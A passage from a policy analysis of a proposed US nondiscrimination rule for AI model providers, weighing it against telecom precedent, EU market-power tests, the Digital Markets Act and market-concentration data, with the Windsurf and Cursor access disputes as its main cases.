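- A provider may not bundle a model with a product that the model does not need. Read literally, this would catch a Claude subscription that includes both the chatbot and Claude Code.
- It may not favor affiliates when it rations scarce computing resources.
- It may not charge customers for switching to another model or for using several at once.
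- It may not use nonpublic business information from a customer's application to compete with that application. Anthropic could still keep logs to detect misuse, but its product teams could not mine them for ideas.
- It may not make access conditional on any of these practices.

Subsection (c) would require providers to publish all prices and discounts, as well as their policies on denying service and on service quality, including who gets priority. Anthropic arranges its largest customers' limits privately, which would be much harder to do under this rule. The draft has no protection for security-sensitive details, so a provider might have to argue over how much of its misuse policy it must reveal.

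Subsection (d) contains the exceptions. Providers would not have to serve companies that a foreign adversary controls or that appear on certain federal sanctions and security lists. The law also would not require them to obstruct compliance with other laws or court orders. Regulators should therefore still be able to have a deployed model changed, since a customer could not use the neutrality rule to demand a version that had to be withdrawn under another law.

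The definitions in subsection (e) are far too broad. They cover any system component that uses "computational, statistical, or machine-learning techniques" to produce outputs from inputs, which would include an ordinary spam filter. They also set no minimum size or market share. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill against self-preferencing by large platforms, would have had federal agencies designate the covered platforms first. Ramzanali and Rajan chose to cover the whole sector, but a small developer would face the same disclosure and legal costs as Anthropic and be less able to afford them. That could increase market concentration among model providers even as it protected the companies buying from them.

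The draft does not settle who would enforce the law. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the FCC or a new agency, possibly alongside state attorneys general and private lawsuits.

### How section 202 works

Ramzanali and Rajan modeled subsection (a) on section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, the main federal ban on discrimination by telephone companies. The FCC and the courts apply section 202 using the three-part test of likeness, difference in treatment and reasonableness.

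Likeness depends on whether customers see a material difference in what the services do. Carriers have sometimes avoided comparison by selling custom packages. In *Competitive Telecommunications Association v. FCC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit accepted the FCC's finding that packages AT&T assembled for large businesses were not "like" the separate services inside them. OpenAI typically uses custom contracts for large partners and could make a similar argument about them.

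Unequal treatment is easy to prove when a company publishes two prices or cuts a customer off, but harder to detect when some customers just get slower answers. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes an audit that repeatedly measures response times and refusals while controlling for region, service tier and type of request. An auditor would flag a persistent gap, for example one above 15 percent over seven days, unless the provider had documented objective reasons for it. The auditor would not need users' private data or the model's parameters. The method would work better for comparing two outside customers than for comparing an outside customer with Claude Code, whose requests may take a different route through Anthropic's systems.

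Carriers have often won disputes over whether their practices were reasonable, particularly in competitive markets. In *Orloff v. FCC* (2003), a mobile phone customer complained that Verizon Wireless gave better deals to people who haggled. The FCC found the practice reasonable because carriers were competing for customers, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision. Anthropic could cite this case and point out that its customers can switch to OpenAI or Google. But Verizon was offering concessions to win business, which is different from turning away a customer willing to pay.

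A 1976 FCC decision is closer to the Windsurf dispute. It struck down carriers' restrictions on reselling private lines, which were circuits that businesses leased for their own use. AT&T then had to sell capacity to companies that would use it to compete for AT&T's customers, because under section 202 a buyer's plan to compete was not enough reason to refuse the sale.

### Windsurf, a capacity shortage and suspected copying

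Ramzanali and Rajan write that their rule would have stopped Anthropic from curtailing Windsurf's access. That is probably the right result, but their draft does not guarantee it. The draft compares "similarly situated" *customers*, whereas Section 202 compares "like" *services*. Anthropic could therefore argue that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same situation as Cursor or Devin. If a judge agreed, the case would end before Anthropic had to justify its decision. Congress could prevent this by specifying that a customer is not differently situated merely because it or its owner competes with the provider.

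Anthropic would then have to show that the cutoff was reasonable. Its capacity argument looks weak, since Windsurf had offered to pay and similar tools kept their access. Its better argument is that OpenAI might have used Windsurf to collect Claude's answers and train its own models on them. TechTalks' *Did Anthropic make a billion-dollar mistake by cutting off Windsurf from Claude?* (2025) described this risk at the time. But OpenAI did not yet own Windsurf, so Anthropic could have demanded a contractual ban on sharing those answers or waited until the purchase closed. OpenAI has a stronger case against Cursor, because SpaceX had finished buying it and Musk had admitted to an earlier violation. Even so, a regulator might ask why closer monitoring would not have been enough.

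The xAI dispute would depend on conduct as well as ownership. The draft covers indirect discrimination, so Anthropic would not be exempt merely because xAI's developers used Claude through Cursor. If they were using Claude to develop a competing model, Anthropic could cite its contractual ban on such use. It would still have to explain why the ban was reasonable and why it applied to xAI staff who used Claude for unrelated programming.

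Suppose instead that Anthropic turns away a new customer because it has no spare computing capacity. Such shortages do occur; in May 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth and seen closer to eightyfold. A carrier that has run out of lines can reasonably make people wait, and so could a model provider. Anthropic could accept customers in the order they applied, much as Morse's company handled telegraph messages, or reduce everyone's limits by the same proportion. It would find it harder to justify favoring "sustainable partnerships" if that meant companies that competitors were unlikely to buy.

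The draft's ban on favoring affiliates during a shortage is stricter because it allows no justification. If Congress extended the ban to Claude Code, Anthropic could not serve its own coding users first. The company could still divert chips from all its customers to train its next model, since that would treat them alike. A regulator would need Anthropic's internal allocation records to check whether a shortage was real and whether the company had caused it by reserving chips for itself.

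A customer might also send enormous numbers of queries to train a copy of the model on its answers. The provider could reasonably suspend an account if it found machine-generated questions covering one subject after another, groups of linked accounts, or repeated attempts to extract the model's reasoning. High volume alone would be weaker evidence, because a company that tests models for its clients might produce similar traffic. The provider would have to keep enough records to tell the two apart, and its case would be harder to prove against a customer with zero data retention.

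A customer who kept collecting answers while a regulator considered the complaint might finish copying the model before the decision. The draft has no rule on whether a provider may suspend access first and justify it afterward. Part 68 allows telephone companies to do this when equipment threatens imminent harm, and the same approach would suit suspected copying.

### The security exception

Because of a drafting error, subsection (d) probably would not protect providers that suspend a customer for misuse. The subsection lists things that the law does not "require" a provider to do. This wording makes sense for an item such as serving a sanctioned company, but the last item is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity" and to deal with security incidents. Read literally, the clause excuses providers from guarding against misuse, which nothing else in the draft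 requires them to do, but does not permit them to refuse service because of misuse.

Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intended the clause as a permission. Their report calls for exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. Some judges would read the clause in light of that purpose, but others would apply the words Congress enacted.

Without a working exception, a provider would have to defend its safeguards as reasonable. It would usually win a case about a suspected criminal, but the cost and uncertainty of litigation might make it slower to act when in doubt. Reasonableness would be no defense to the outright bans in subsection (b). For example, a provider that gave scarce capacity to an affiliated security firm during a cyberattack would break the rule against favoring affiliates, even if the decision was sensible.

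The law should include an exception allowing providers to take reasonable steps to prevent or respond to misuse, but the scope of that exception is harder to settle. If it covered only malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal requests, many decisions by Anthropic's biological classifier would be open to challenge, because a request for help with dangerous biology may come from an honest researcher and break no law. An exception for any risk the provider considered serious would be too broad, since a provider could describe a competitor's coding tool as a security risk. Congress could extend the exception to serious physical harm and require providers to apply the same safeguards to their own products and explain any difference to the regulator.

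### The freedom to choose customers

American antitrust law generally lets a company decide whom to sell to, even if the buyer is a competitor. The leading modern case is *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Verizon had a legal duty to give rival telephone companies access to its local network in New York, and regulators found that it had failed to fill their orders properly. A law firm that bought service from one of those rivals sued Verizon for monopolization. The Supreme Court ruled that Verizon's poor service to its competitors did not violate the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute.

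The Court reasoned that forced sharing may "lessen the incentive for the monopolist, the rival, or both to invest." It would also require judges to set prices and other terms, which they are poorly suited to do, and the negotiations might help competitors collude. The Court distinguished *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a ski company had ended a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor and then refused to sell it lift tickets even at the retail price. Windsurf was in a similar position to the smaller ski company, since Anthropic had been selling to it voluntarily and Windsurf had offered to keep paying. But a monopolization claim also requires monopoly power, and Anthropic's share of API spending in 2025 was only about 40 percent by one estimate.

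The Court's concern about investment also applies to model providers. A company that spends billions of dollars on training may spend less if it must sell access to the resulting model to its closest competitors, especially if they can learn from the model's answers. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, makes a broader case against regulating the AI industry in advance. Barnett argues that partnerships between technology platforms and model developers most likely reflect an efficient division of labor, in which the platforms supply money and computing infrastructure. A strict ban on favoring affiliates could disrupt such partnerships. For instance, an investor that paid for a data center might reasonably expect first use of some of its capacity.

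A neutrality law could also backfire. The draft's test is whether a provider treats its customers equally, so withholding a new model from all of them would not violate it. If the duty were burdensome, Anthropic might delay a new model's API release and offer it only through Claude Code and its other products, which would leave both Windsurf and Cursor worse off.

Supporters of neutrality can reply that *Trinko* limits antitrust suits but leaves Congress free to impose duties. The Court left Verizon's duties under the 1996 telecommunications law in place, and saw less need for antitrust liability partly because regulators had already responded to the violations. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a statute because antitrust cases are slow and would have to deal with one provider at a time. *An Antimonopoly Approach* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) also favors setting rules in advance. *Monopolization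 in Generative AI Market* instead proposes amending the Sherman Act.

In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue that without neutrality people would lose the best email or coding tools, because startups will not build them if their supplier can copy their products or cut them off. Wheeler chaired the FCC when it adopted net neutrality rules in 2015. He and Ramzanali want Congress or state legislatures to act, and Ramzanali repeated the request to Congress in July without endorsing a particular bill.

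The objection about investment is weaker against this proposal than it was in *Trinko*. Verizon had to share parts of its network at regulated prices, whereas a neutrality law would let Anthropic set its own price as long as it charged similar customers the same. Windsurf was asking to pay that price. The risk of copying is a better reason for refusal, but it justifies refusing customers who have copied a model, or whose owners have a record of doing so, rather than every customer a competitor might buy.

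A narrower law could address what happened to Windsurf with less interference. It would forbid a provider from cutting off or slowing an existing customer merely because the customer, or its prospective owner, was a competitor. The provider would have to give reasons and, except in an emergency, several weeks' notice. OpenAI's contract with Cursor suggests such notice is practical. Providers could still screen requests, retain logs and ration capacity. A regulator would have to examine the reason for a particular cutoff instead of comparing every customer's terms.

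## European market-power tests applied to the model market

The neutrality law that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted would bind every company that sells access to a model, whatever its size. Under European telecom law, by contrast, a regulator usually has to show that a company has too much power in a particular market before making it open its network to rivals. A similar approach to model APIs would spare small developers, but the evidence about market power it depends on is still poor.

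### How European telecom regulators decide who owes access

The rules are in the European Electronic Communications Code, a 2018 EU directive that national regulators such as France's Arcep apply. A regulator first defines the market by identifying which services customers would accept as substitutes, and in what geographic area. One common method is to imagine that a single company controlled a whole group of services and permanently raised prices by 5 to 10 percent. If enough customers would switch to other services to make the increase unprofitable, the market is wider than that group.

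The regulator then applies the three-criteria test to decide whether the market needs special rules at all. All three of these conditions must hold:

- High and lasting barriers keep new companies out.
- The market is not moving toward effective competition, even allowing for changes the regulator expects over the next few years.
- Competition law alone would not be enough to deal with the problem.

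The European Commission publishes a list of markets that it expects to meet the test. The list had 18 markets in 2003 but only two in 2020.

If a market meets the test, the regulator looks for a company with significant market power, meaning one that can act largely independently of its competitors and customers. This is the same standard as dominance in EU competition law, where holding a market share above 50 percent for some time is normally enough evidence. Regulators also consider how easily customers can switch and whether the company controls facilities that others cannot easily copy. Several companies can hold this power jointly if they have reason to act as one without an explicit agreement.

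The regulator chooses a remedy only after finding that a company has market power. It can make the company publish its terms, treat customers alike, keep separate accounts, give access to particular facilities or charge a regulated price. The remedy must be proportionate, and before ordering access the regulator must consider whether rivals could build their own facilities and how much the owner invested. It normally has to repeat the analysis within five years and remove the duties if the company has lost its market power.

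This procedure avoids burdening companies that could not harm competition, but it is slow. Windsurf's reduced service lasted about six weeks, and a market analysis would have taken far longer. Under a rule that binds every provider, Windsurf could have complained on the day it received notice.

Europe has one such rule in telecoms, the Open Internet Regulation of 2015. It binds all internet access providers, large or small, and gives users the right to reach and share the content of their choice. Arcep and BEREC, the body through which Europe's telecom regulators coordinate, have warned that generative AI could narrow that choice if people come to depend on AI services to find things online. Arcep has argued for extending the principle of openness to those services. The regulation does not cover them, and the regulators' concern is mainly what users can see and publish, whereas Windsurf needed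 a model supplier.

### The Digital Markets Act and generative AI

The EU's Digital Markets Act falls between a full market analysis and a universal rule. It applies to gatekeepers, large companies that the Commission designates for particular "core platform services" such as search engines, app stores and operating systems. The Commission presumes that a company qualifies if it has either a market value of at least €75 billion or annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion, and if its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. It can also designate a company below those thresholds after a qualitative investigation. A gatekeeper then has six months to comply with a fixed set of duties, whereas a telecom regulator chooses duties to suit each case.

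In April 2026 the European Commission declined to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI. Its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) found that the act was "fit for purpose" and did not need amending. The act then covered seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services, none of which was a stand-alone AI model or chatbot.

The European Commission asked companies and the public about AI, and a Commission staff paper sorts the answers into three groups. Many respondents wanted stricter enforcement of the existing rules. Many others wanted to extend the act, for example by adding a category for AI models and chatbots. A smaller group, including gatekeepers and their affiliates, said competition was strong and new rules would be premature.

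Some of those who wanted an extension suggested requiring companies to transfer their models' parameters. This would give rivals much more than API access, and the provider would lose control over misuse, as it does when it releases an open-weight model.

The Commission could still act later. It will consider whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, a category already in the act, and whether to open an investigation into adding a new category. As of April, no company had reported a virtual assistant that met the size thresholds. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, criticized the Commission for continuing with "business as usual" instead of adapting the act to new technology.

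ChatGPT may also come under the Digital Markets Act as a search engine. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law about risks such as harm to elections and minors. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that a gatekeeper designation "no longer looks far-fetched," since the Digital Markets Act also covers search engines. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million EU users, far more than the gatekeeper threshold, but it may not yet have exceeded that threshold for the required three years.

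Such a designation would do little to help a company in Windsurf's position. It would cover the consumer search service, and its duties would mostly concern websites that want to appear in the results and rival search engines that want data. But a coding startup buys the underlying model as an input for its own product. The act's user thresholds also fit APIs poorly, because the people who use a coding assistant are the startup's customers and may not know which company's model it uses.

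Cloud computing is a closer precedent because businesses also buy it as an input. On December 8, 2026, the Commission designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as gatekeepers by the qualitative route. Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers* reported that the Commission cited proprietary features that make switching difficult and found that large investments in AI services reinforce customers' dependence. The investigations took almost 13 months and the companies have another six months to comply, whereas OpenAI announced and completed its withdrawal from Cursor in less than three months.

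### Market shares and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index

To apply the telecom test to model APIs, a regulator would first have to decide which products compete with each other. The market might include every model API, only the most capable models, or only models good enough for a particular job such as coding. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, says businesses spent $12.5 billion on foundation model APIs in 2025. It estimates that Anthropic had 40 percent of this spending, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. In coding alone, it puts Anthropic's share at 54 percent and OpenAI's at 21 percent.

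Menlo has a financial interest in the result because it led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and took part in the next, as Gülen (2025) reported for the news site Dataconomy. Its market shares are also estimates. Menlo surveyed about 500 US decision-makers on how they divided their work among models, weighted the answers by the size of each application and checked them against published financial figures. A European regulator would need sales records from its own market.

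The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every company in a market. It runs from near zero, for a market with many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The three leaders' shares give 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770. Aigazine's *Anthropic Captures 40% of Enterprise LLM Market* puts Meta at 8 percent, which adds 64, bringing the total to about 2,830. The remaining 4 percent would add at most 16, if one company held it all.

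Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. The model market easily exceeds that threshold, and also exceeds the previous one of 2,500. US agencies use the index to screen mergers, and in a highly concentrated market they presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points. A high index alone does not show that any company has significant market power or should have to give access to its rivals.

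Other estimates also put the market above 1,800 but differ on which company leads it. In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025) measured usage instead of spending and gave Anthropic 32 percent, OpenAI 25, Google 20, Meta 9 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1, for an index of about 2,130. a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* gave OpenAI about 56 percent of spending, which alone puts the index above 3,100. Menlo and a16z are both venture investors in the company their own survey ranked first.

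The newest figures, from July 2026, cover customers of Slash, a business banking company. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (Slash, 2026) reported that OpenAI's share of these customers' AI spending had fallen from 49.92 to 29.97 percent, while all companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic together had just over 2 percent. That leaves Anthropic with about 68 percent and gives an index of roughly 5,500. But the figures combine API bills with subscriptions, and a few large charges can move them. Google's near absence suggests that they also miss much of what companies spend through cloud contracts. The sample is too narrow to establish that Anthropic dominates the market.

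### How easily a leader can lose its position

Concentration is less worrying in a contestable market, one in which competitors can overcome the barriers to entry and take customers from the leader. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index cannot measure this, as Menlo's own figures demonstrate:

| Company | Share in 2023 | Squared | Share in 2025 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 2,500 | 27% | 729 |
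| Anthropic | 12% | 144 | 40% | 1,600 |
| Google | 7% | 49 | 21% | 441 |
| Total | 69% | 2,693 | 88% | 2,770 |

The three companies' contribution to the index hardly changed in two years, but OpenAI lost nearly half its share and Anthropic more than tripled its own. These shifts are strong evidence that a leading provider can lose its customers. In cloud computing, by contrast, Amazon and Microsoft have kept their lead for about 20 years, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, bulut bilişim hizmetlerinde Amazon ve Microsoft'u "eşik bekçisi" olarak belirledi*.

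Less reassuringly, the table also shows that the same three companies increased their combined share from 69 to 88 percent, so they competed mostly with each other. A customer unhappy with one of them had good alternatives, but fewer customers were buying from anyone outside the group.

Many customers already use several providers. a16z cites the data firm Yipit's panel of about 1,000 companies, in which around 85 percent used OpenAI and 55 percent used Anthropic, so at least about 40 percent must have used both. A company with two accounts can move work between them more easily than a household could change its telephone line. But the panel counts both APIs and ready-made applications, and an employee's ChatGPT account would not help a startup switch providers if its product was built around Claude.

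Prices are harder to interpret. On July 17, 2026, a million output tokens cost $6 from GPT-5.6 Luna, $25 from Claude Opus 4.8 and $50 from Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). Anthropic's high prices could reflect market power, or just better models. PitchBook points out that the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of finishing a task, since a cheap model may need many attempts. A regulator would have to track the cost of completed tasks over time and see whether customers left when it rose.

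Open-weight models put some limit on what providers can charge. By late 2026 the best of them were roughly three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A business that can accept that lag can rent an open-weight model from any host. But few businesses did so in mid-2025, when Meta and DeepSeek together had only a tenth of usage in Menlo's survey.

A three-month lag can also matter a great deal to an access seeker. Tully and colleagues attribute part of Cursor's success against GitHub Copilot to its ability to offer new models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as soon as they launched. If programmers choose their tools that way, a startup without the newest model may lose them before an open-weight substitute arrives. That startup's bottleneck is early access to the best model, which a market definition covering every API would miss.

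### The natural-monopoly debate

A market is a natural monopoly if one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 per million tokens to serve. If a provider sells 100 trillion tokens, training adds $10 per million, so its average cost is $15 per million. If it sells ten times as many, the average falls to $6. Two companies that split the larger volume equally would each have an average cost of $7, because both would have paid for training.

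In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued on these grounds that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly. They also cited other barriers to entry, including first-mover advantage and the scarcity of chips, data and specialists. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where open-weight models were already common, and saw less need for competition policy there. For the frontier, they proposed keeping the market open to new entrants and regulating the leading providers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for price, quality, safety and equal access. A 2024 RAND report by Jon Schmid and colleagues on natural-monopoly conditions in the foundation model market likewise pointed to high fixed costs and economies of scale.

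The simple calculation assumes that the two models are interchangeable, but customers may prefer one for coding and the other for something else. It also assumes that each extra token costs the same to serve, although providers have been short of chips. Finally, it treats training as a one-time expense, but a provider has to pay again for every new generation, which gives rivals repeated chances to catch up. Three years after Vipra and Korinek wrote, the three frontier developers they discussed, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were all still selling leading models. This fits their milder prediction of a small number of producers better than a prediction of monopoly.

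They also describe a trade-off for safety. A company with few rivals may feel less pressure to release models quickly and may invest more in preventing accidents and misuse. But if much of the economy relies on one model, a single flaw can cause failures in many places at once, and its provider may gain too much influence over its regulators. More competition is therefore not always safer, which is a reason to write safety rules that do not depend on market concentration.

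Narechania and Sitaraman make the broadest case for utility-style rules. They divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. The first two are highly concentrated, and companies such as Google operate in several layers. They argue that companies with this much control can overcharge customers, favor their own products, copy other people's applications and make it hard for customers to leave. They also worry that the failure of one supplier could disrupt critical infrastructure and threaten national security.

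Their remedies include structural separation, nondiscrimination, open access, regulated rates and interoperability rules, alongside publicly run alternatives. They argue that AI's pace of change is no reason not to regulate it, because the industry's structure is fairly stable even if products change every few months, and waiting would give the leading companies time to entrench themselves. They also expect open-source development to be only an imperfect substitute for other competition.

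Later evidence supports part of this. The leading three model companies have stayed the same since 2023, and two of the three large cloud companies kept their positions long enough for the Commission to designate them. But model providers' rankings have been much less stable. The case for utility-style rules is therefore stronger for cloud computing than for models, and evidence about one layer should not be used to justify a rule for another.

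One reply to the evidence of turnover is that the market could be a serial monopoly, in which one company after another dominates for a while. An access seeker would still face a bottleneck, even though its owner changed from time to time. Coding is the best example. According to Tully and colleagues, Anthropic's models led the coding leaderboards almost continuously for 18 months after June 2024. A startup that lost access during that period could have gone out of business before anyone overtook Anthropic.

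This reply shows that temporary power can do harm, but it does not justify permanent regulation. Competitors spend billions on the next model partly because they hope to profit from a lead. A lasting duty makes more sense if a company can use one period of leadership to secure the next, for instance by buying up scarce chips or cutting off the applications that bring customers to its rivals. OpenAI did not manage this after 2023, but Anthropic may, since it now sells both the leading coding model and a popular coding assistant.

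### Applying the three criteria

The market for frontier models probably meets the first criterion, high and lasting barriers to entry. Few companies can afford to train such a model, and the cost is unlikely to fall soon enough to let many more in. Open-weight developers have come close to the frontier, but they too need large sums and scarce chips.

The second criterion is the hardest to satisfy because a regulator would have to conclude that the market is not moving toward effective competition, even though its leader lost nearly half its share in two years. The regulator could cite the growing combined share of the top three, but three capable rivals may be enough for effective competition if they compete hard for customers. The three-month gap with open-weight models also makes it risky to predict that today's barriers will last.

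On the third, Europe has applied competition law more actively than *Trinko* allows in the United States. The European Commission staff paper recounts that the Commission opened an antitrust case in December 2025, after Meta barred other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, and was considering temporary orders by February 2026. That is quick for antitrust, but WhatsApp already had gatekeeper status, and a case against a company with no clear dominance would be harder.

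Even if the market met all three criteria, no provider clearly has significant market power in it. Anthropic's 40 percent share is below the level at which EU law normally infers dominance, and a16z's survey would make OpenAI the likelier candidate instead. Joint market power is also unlikely. Companies can coordinate without an agreement only if they can predict one another's behavior, which is difficult when products change every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic also responded differently to SpaceX's purchase of Cursor.

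Coding is a closer case. Menlo estimates that Anthropic's share there rose from 42 to 54 percent in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic competes with the coding tools that buy from it. A regulator would want to know whether the share had lasted, and how many programmers would leave Cursor if it lost Claude. If the regulator concluded that Anthropic had significant market power, it could start with a modest remedy from the telecom code, forbidding the company to withdraw access it has already granted. That is close to the protection Windsurf needed.

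Such an order could leave Anthropic's safeguards intact, because the regulator would write it for one company and could include explicit exceptions for misuse prevention, logging and official orders to change a model. The telecom code's five-year review period would be far too long, since OpenAI's lead disappeared in two years. A period of twelve to eighteen months would be more sensible, although each review would take up much of that time.

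A market-power test would be a bad way to decide who owes safety duties, because a small developer with no market power can release a dangerous model. A customer whom Anthropic refused for misuse could also go to a provider that no access rule covers, so rules on misuse have to depend on what a model can do.

### Whether access duties could entrench the leaders

An access duty can protect companies that build on a model while reducing the incentive to build a competing one. A coding startup with guaranteed access to Claude has less need to train its own model or help an open-weight developer improve one. Its payments also help Anthropic fund the next Claude. If most startups relied on Claude in this way, competition could increase in the applications market but decrease in the model market.

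Even without an access duty, companies have been shifting from building AI systems to buying them. Tully and colleagues found that the share of AI systems that companies built internally fell from 47 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025. Most of those companies were never going to train a frontier model, so the figures are weak evidence of what a duty would do. Its effect on the few firms that could train one, such as the owner of a large coding tool, matters more. OpenAI's withdrawal from Cursor gave SpaceX a strong reason to improve its own models, and a guarantee of continued access would have weakened that reason.

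The strength of this effect depends mostly on price. A duty to sell at a low regulated price would make renting Claude cheaper than any alternative, and disputes over leased telephone lines centered on much the same problem. If Anthropic could still set its own price, a startup that found Claude expensive would still have as much reason to look elsewhere. Protection against a sudden cutoff mainly removes the reason to build a model as a backup.

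Compliance costs could also entrench the leading providers, but less under a market-power test than under a universal rule. The European Commission says its gatekeeper rules impose no compliance costs on other companies. A new model developer exempt under a similar test could offer a favored partner exclusive access or a steep discount to win its first customers, which the American draft might forbid as discrimination. However, a provider near the test's threshold might limit its API sales to stay below it and keep its best model for its own products.

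## Unbundling of local telephone networks after 1996

In 1996 Congress tried to bring competition to local telephone service by making the established companies, known as incumbents, lease parts of their networks to new entrants. The FCC and the courts then argued for nine years about which parts incumbents had to lease and at what price. Much of the argument was about whether entrants with cheap access to an incumbent's network would ever build their own.

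### The duty to lease and the "impair" test

Section 251(c)(3), in the U.S. Code's *Interconnection* (2011), requires an incumbent to give any requesting carrier access to individual "network elements" wherever technically feasible, on just, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. The entrant may combine the elements into a service of its own. Congress left the choice of elements to the FCC, which had to consider whether access to proprietary elements was "necessary" and whether lack of access to other elements would "impair" the entrant's ability to offer its service.

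The FCC's first list had seven elements. The most important were the loop, the wire from a customer's building to the local exchange, and the switch, the machine in the exchange that connects calls. The others included the incumbent's ordering and billing software and the lines between exchanges. Incumbents had to lease all seven everywhere, because the FCC considered an entrant impaired if lacking an element would raise its costs or lower the quality of its service at all.

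The U.S. Supreme Court (1999) threw out that list in *AT&T v. Iowa Utilities Board* because the FCC had ignored whether entrants could buy an element elsewhere or supply it themselves. The Court added that a company whose profits fall from 100 to 99 percent of its investment can still provide its service, so a small loss of profit does not by itself show that the company is "impaired." Justice Souter disagreed, arguing that a person without a ladder is "impaired" in changing a light bulb even if a chair would do. The majority instead compared the entrants to someone who has a ladder tall enough for the job and wants one half an inch taller.

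The Court let entrants offer service entirely over leased elements, and it stopped incumbents from separating elements that were already connected. An entrant could therefore rent a complete telephone service, including the loop, switching and transport, and add little more than marketing and billing. The industry called this combination of leased elements the platform.

### TELRIC pricing

The FCC set the rent by total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. Under this method, a regulator estimates what an element would cost in the most efficient network that current technology allows, keeping only the locations of the incumbent's existing exchanges, and ignores what the incumbent actually spent. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002) gives an example of a loop that costs $100 to build and $1 a year to run. Interest on the investment adds $10 a year and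 depreciation over an 11-year life adds about $9, so the annual cost is $20.

Incumbents complained that this method would let them recover far less than they had spent. They estimated that an efficient new national system would cost $180 billion, while their accounts valued the existing one at about $342 billion. The Court had little faith in those accounts, partly because telephone companies had long had reason to overstate their costs to regulators.

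The incumbents also argued that no entrant would build anything it could lease at such low prices. They said even an entrant with better technology would not build, because the regulator would then cut everyone's rent to match. The Court answered that rents changed slowly, since state regulators usually set them for three or four years at a time. It also argued that low rents for some elements could encourage entrants to build others. Suppose an entrant can afford to spend $107. If the elements it cannot build rent for $100 and it can supply its own switch for $7, it will enter and build the switch, but if the rent rises to $110, it will stay out.

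Entrants claimed to have invested $55 billion in new facilities between 1996 and 2000, and the Court considered this enough to show that the FCC's choice was reasonable. It upheld TELRIC as "a reasonable policy for now" without deciding whether another method would have produced more investment. Justice Breyer dissented on this point, arguing that companies sharing a facility do not compete over it.

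The incumbents' last objection matters most for AI models. They said rapid technological change would make their equipment obsolete before they had recovered its cost. The Court agreed that switches were changing quickly, but loops made up about 48 percent of the network and still consisted of copper wire or fiber. State regulators could also assume a shorter equipment life where the evidence supported it. If the loop in the Court's example lasted only five years, depreciation would rise to $20 a year and the total to $31.

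### The FCC's retreat

After its 1999 defeat, the FCC ruled that an entrant was impaired if the lack of an element "materially" reduced its ability to offer service. The D.C. Circuit rejected this standard in 2002. It said the FCC should have distinguished the extra costs any new company faces from costs linked to natural monopoly. It also faulted the FCC for applying the same rule in every market and for paying too little attention to how sharing affected investment. The court struck down a related rule on line sharing, which let entrants use part of a copper loop for broadband, because the FCC had not properly considered competition from cable.

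In 2003 the FCC tried a third definition, under which an entrant was impaired if it faced barriers likely to make entry uneconomic, after counting all its potential revenue and any advantages it had. The FCC found that entrants serving homes and small businesses were impaired without leased switching, mainly because of the cost of moving each customer's loop by hand from the incumbent's switch to the entrant's. Conditions varied from place to place, so the FCC asked state regulators to make exceptions. A state had to end the leasing of switches in any market with three competitors besides the incumbent, or with two independent companies offering switching to others.

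In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not hand this decision to the states and that the nationwide finding was too broad to survive without the exceptions. After eight years, the FCC still had no lawful rule for the platform.

The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2005) ended the duty to lease switching for homes and small businesses. Entrants could not add customers on the platform and had a year to move existing ones off it, meanwhile paying the old rent plus one dollar a month. The FCC kept the duty for some other elements but tied it to local conditions. For example, an incumbent no longer had to lease a common type of high-capacity business loop where its exchange served at least 60,000 business lines and at least four competitors had fiber connections there.

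Michael Copps, one of two dissenting commissioners, said the decision "effectively dismantles wireline competition", according to InternetNews' *FCC Grants Bells More Local Relief*. Later line counts partly support his claim.

### Line counts and investment

These figures come from the FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* (2008), in millions of lines except for the last row:

| | December 1999 | June 2004 | December 2007 |
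|---|---|---|---|
| Loops leased with switching | 0.5 | 17.1 | 5.5 |
| Loops leased without switching | 1.0 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Entrants' lines over cable | 0.3 | 3.3 | 8.4 |
| Entrants' own lines, excluding cable | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Entrants' share of all lines | 4.3% | 17.8% | 18.1% |

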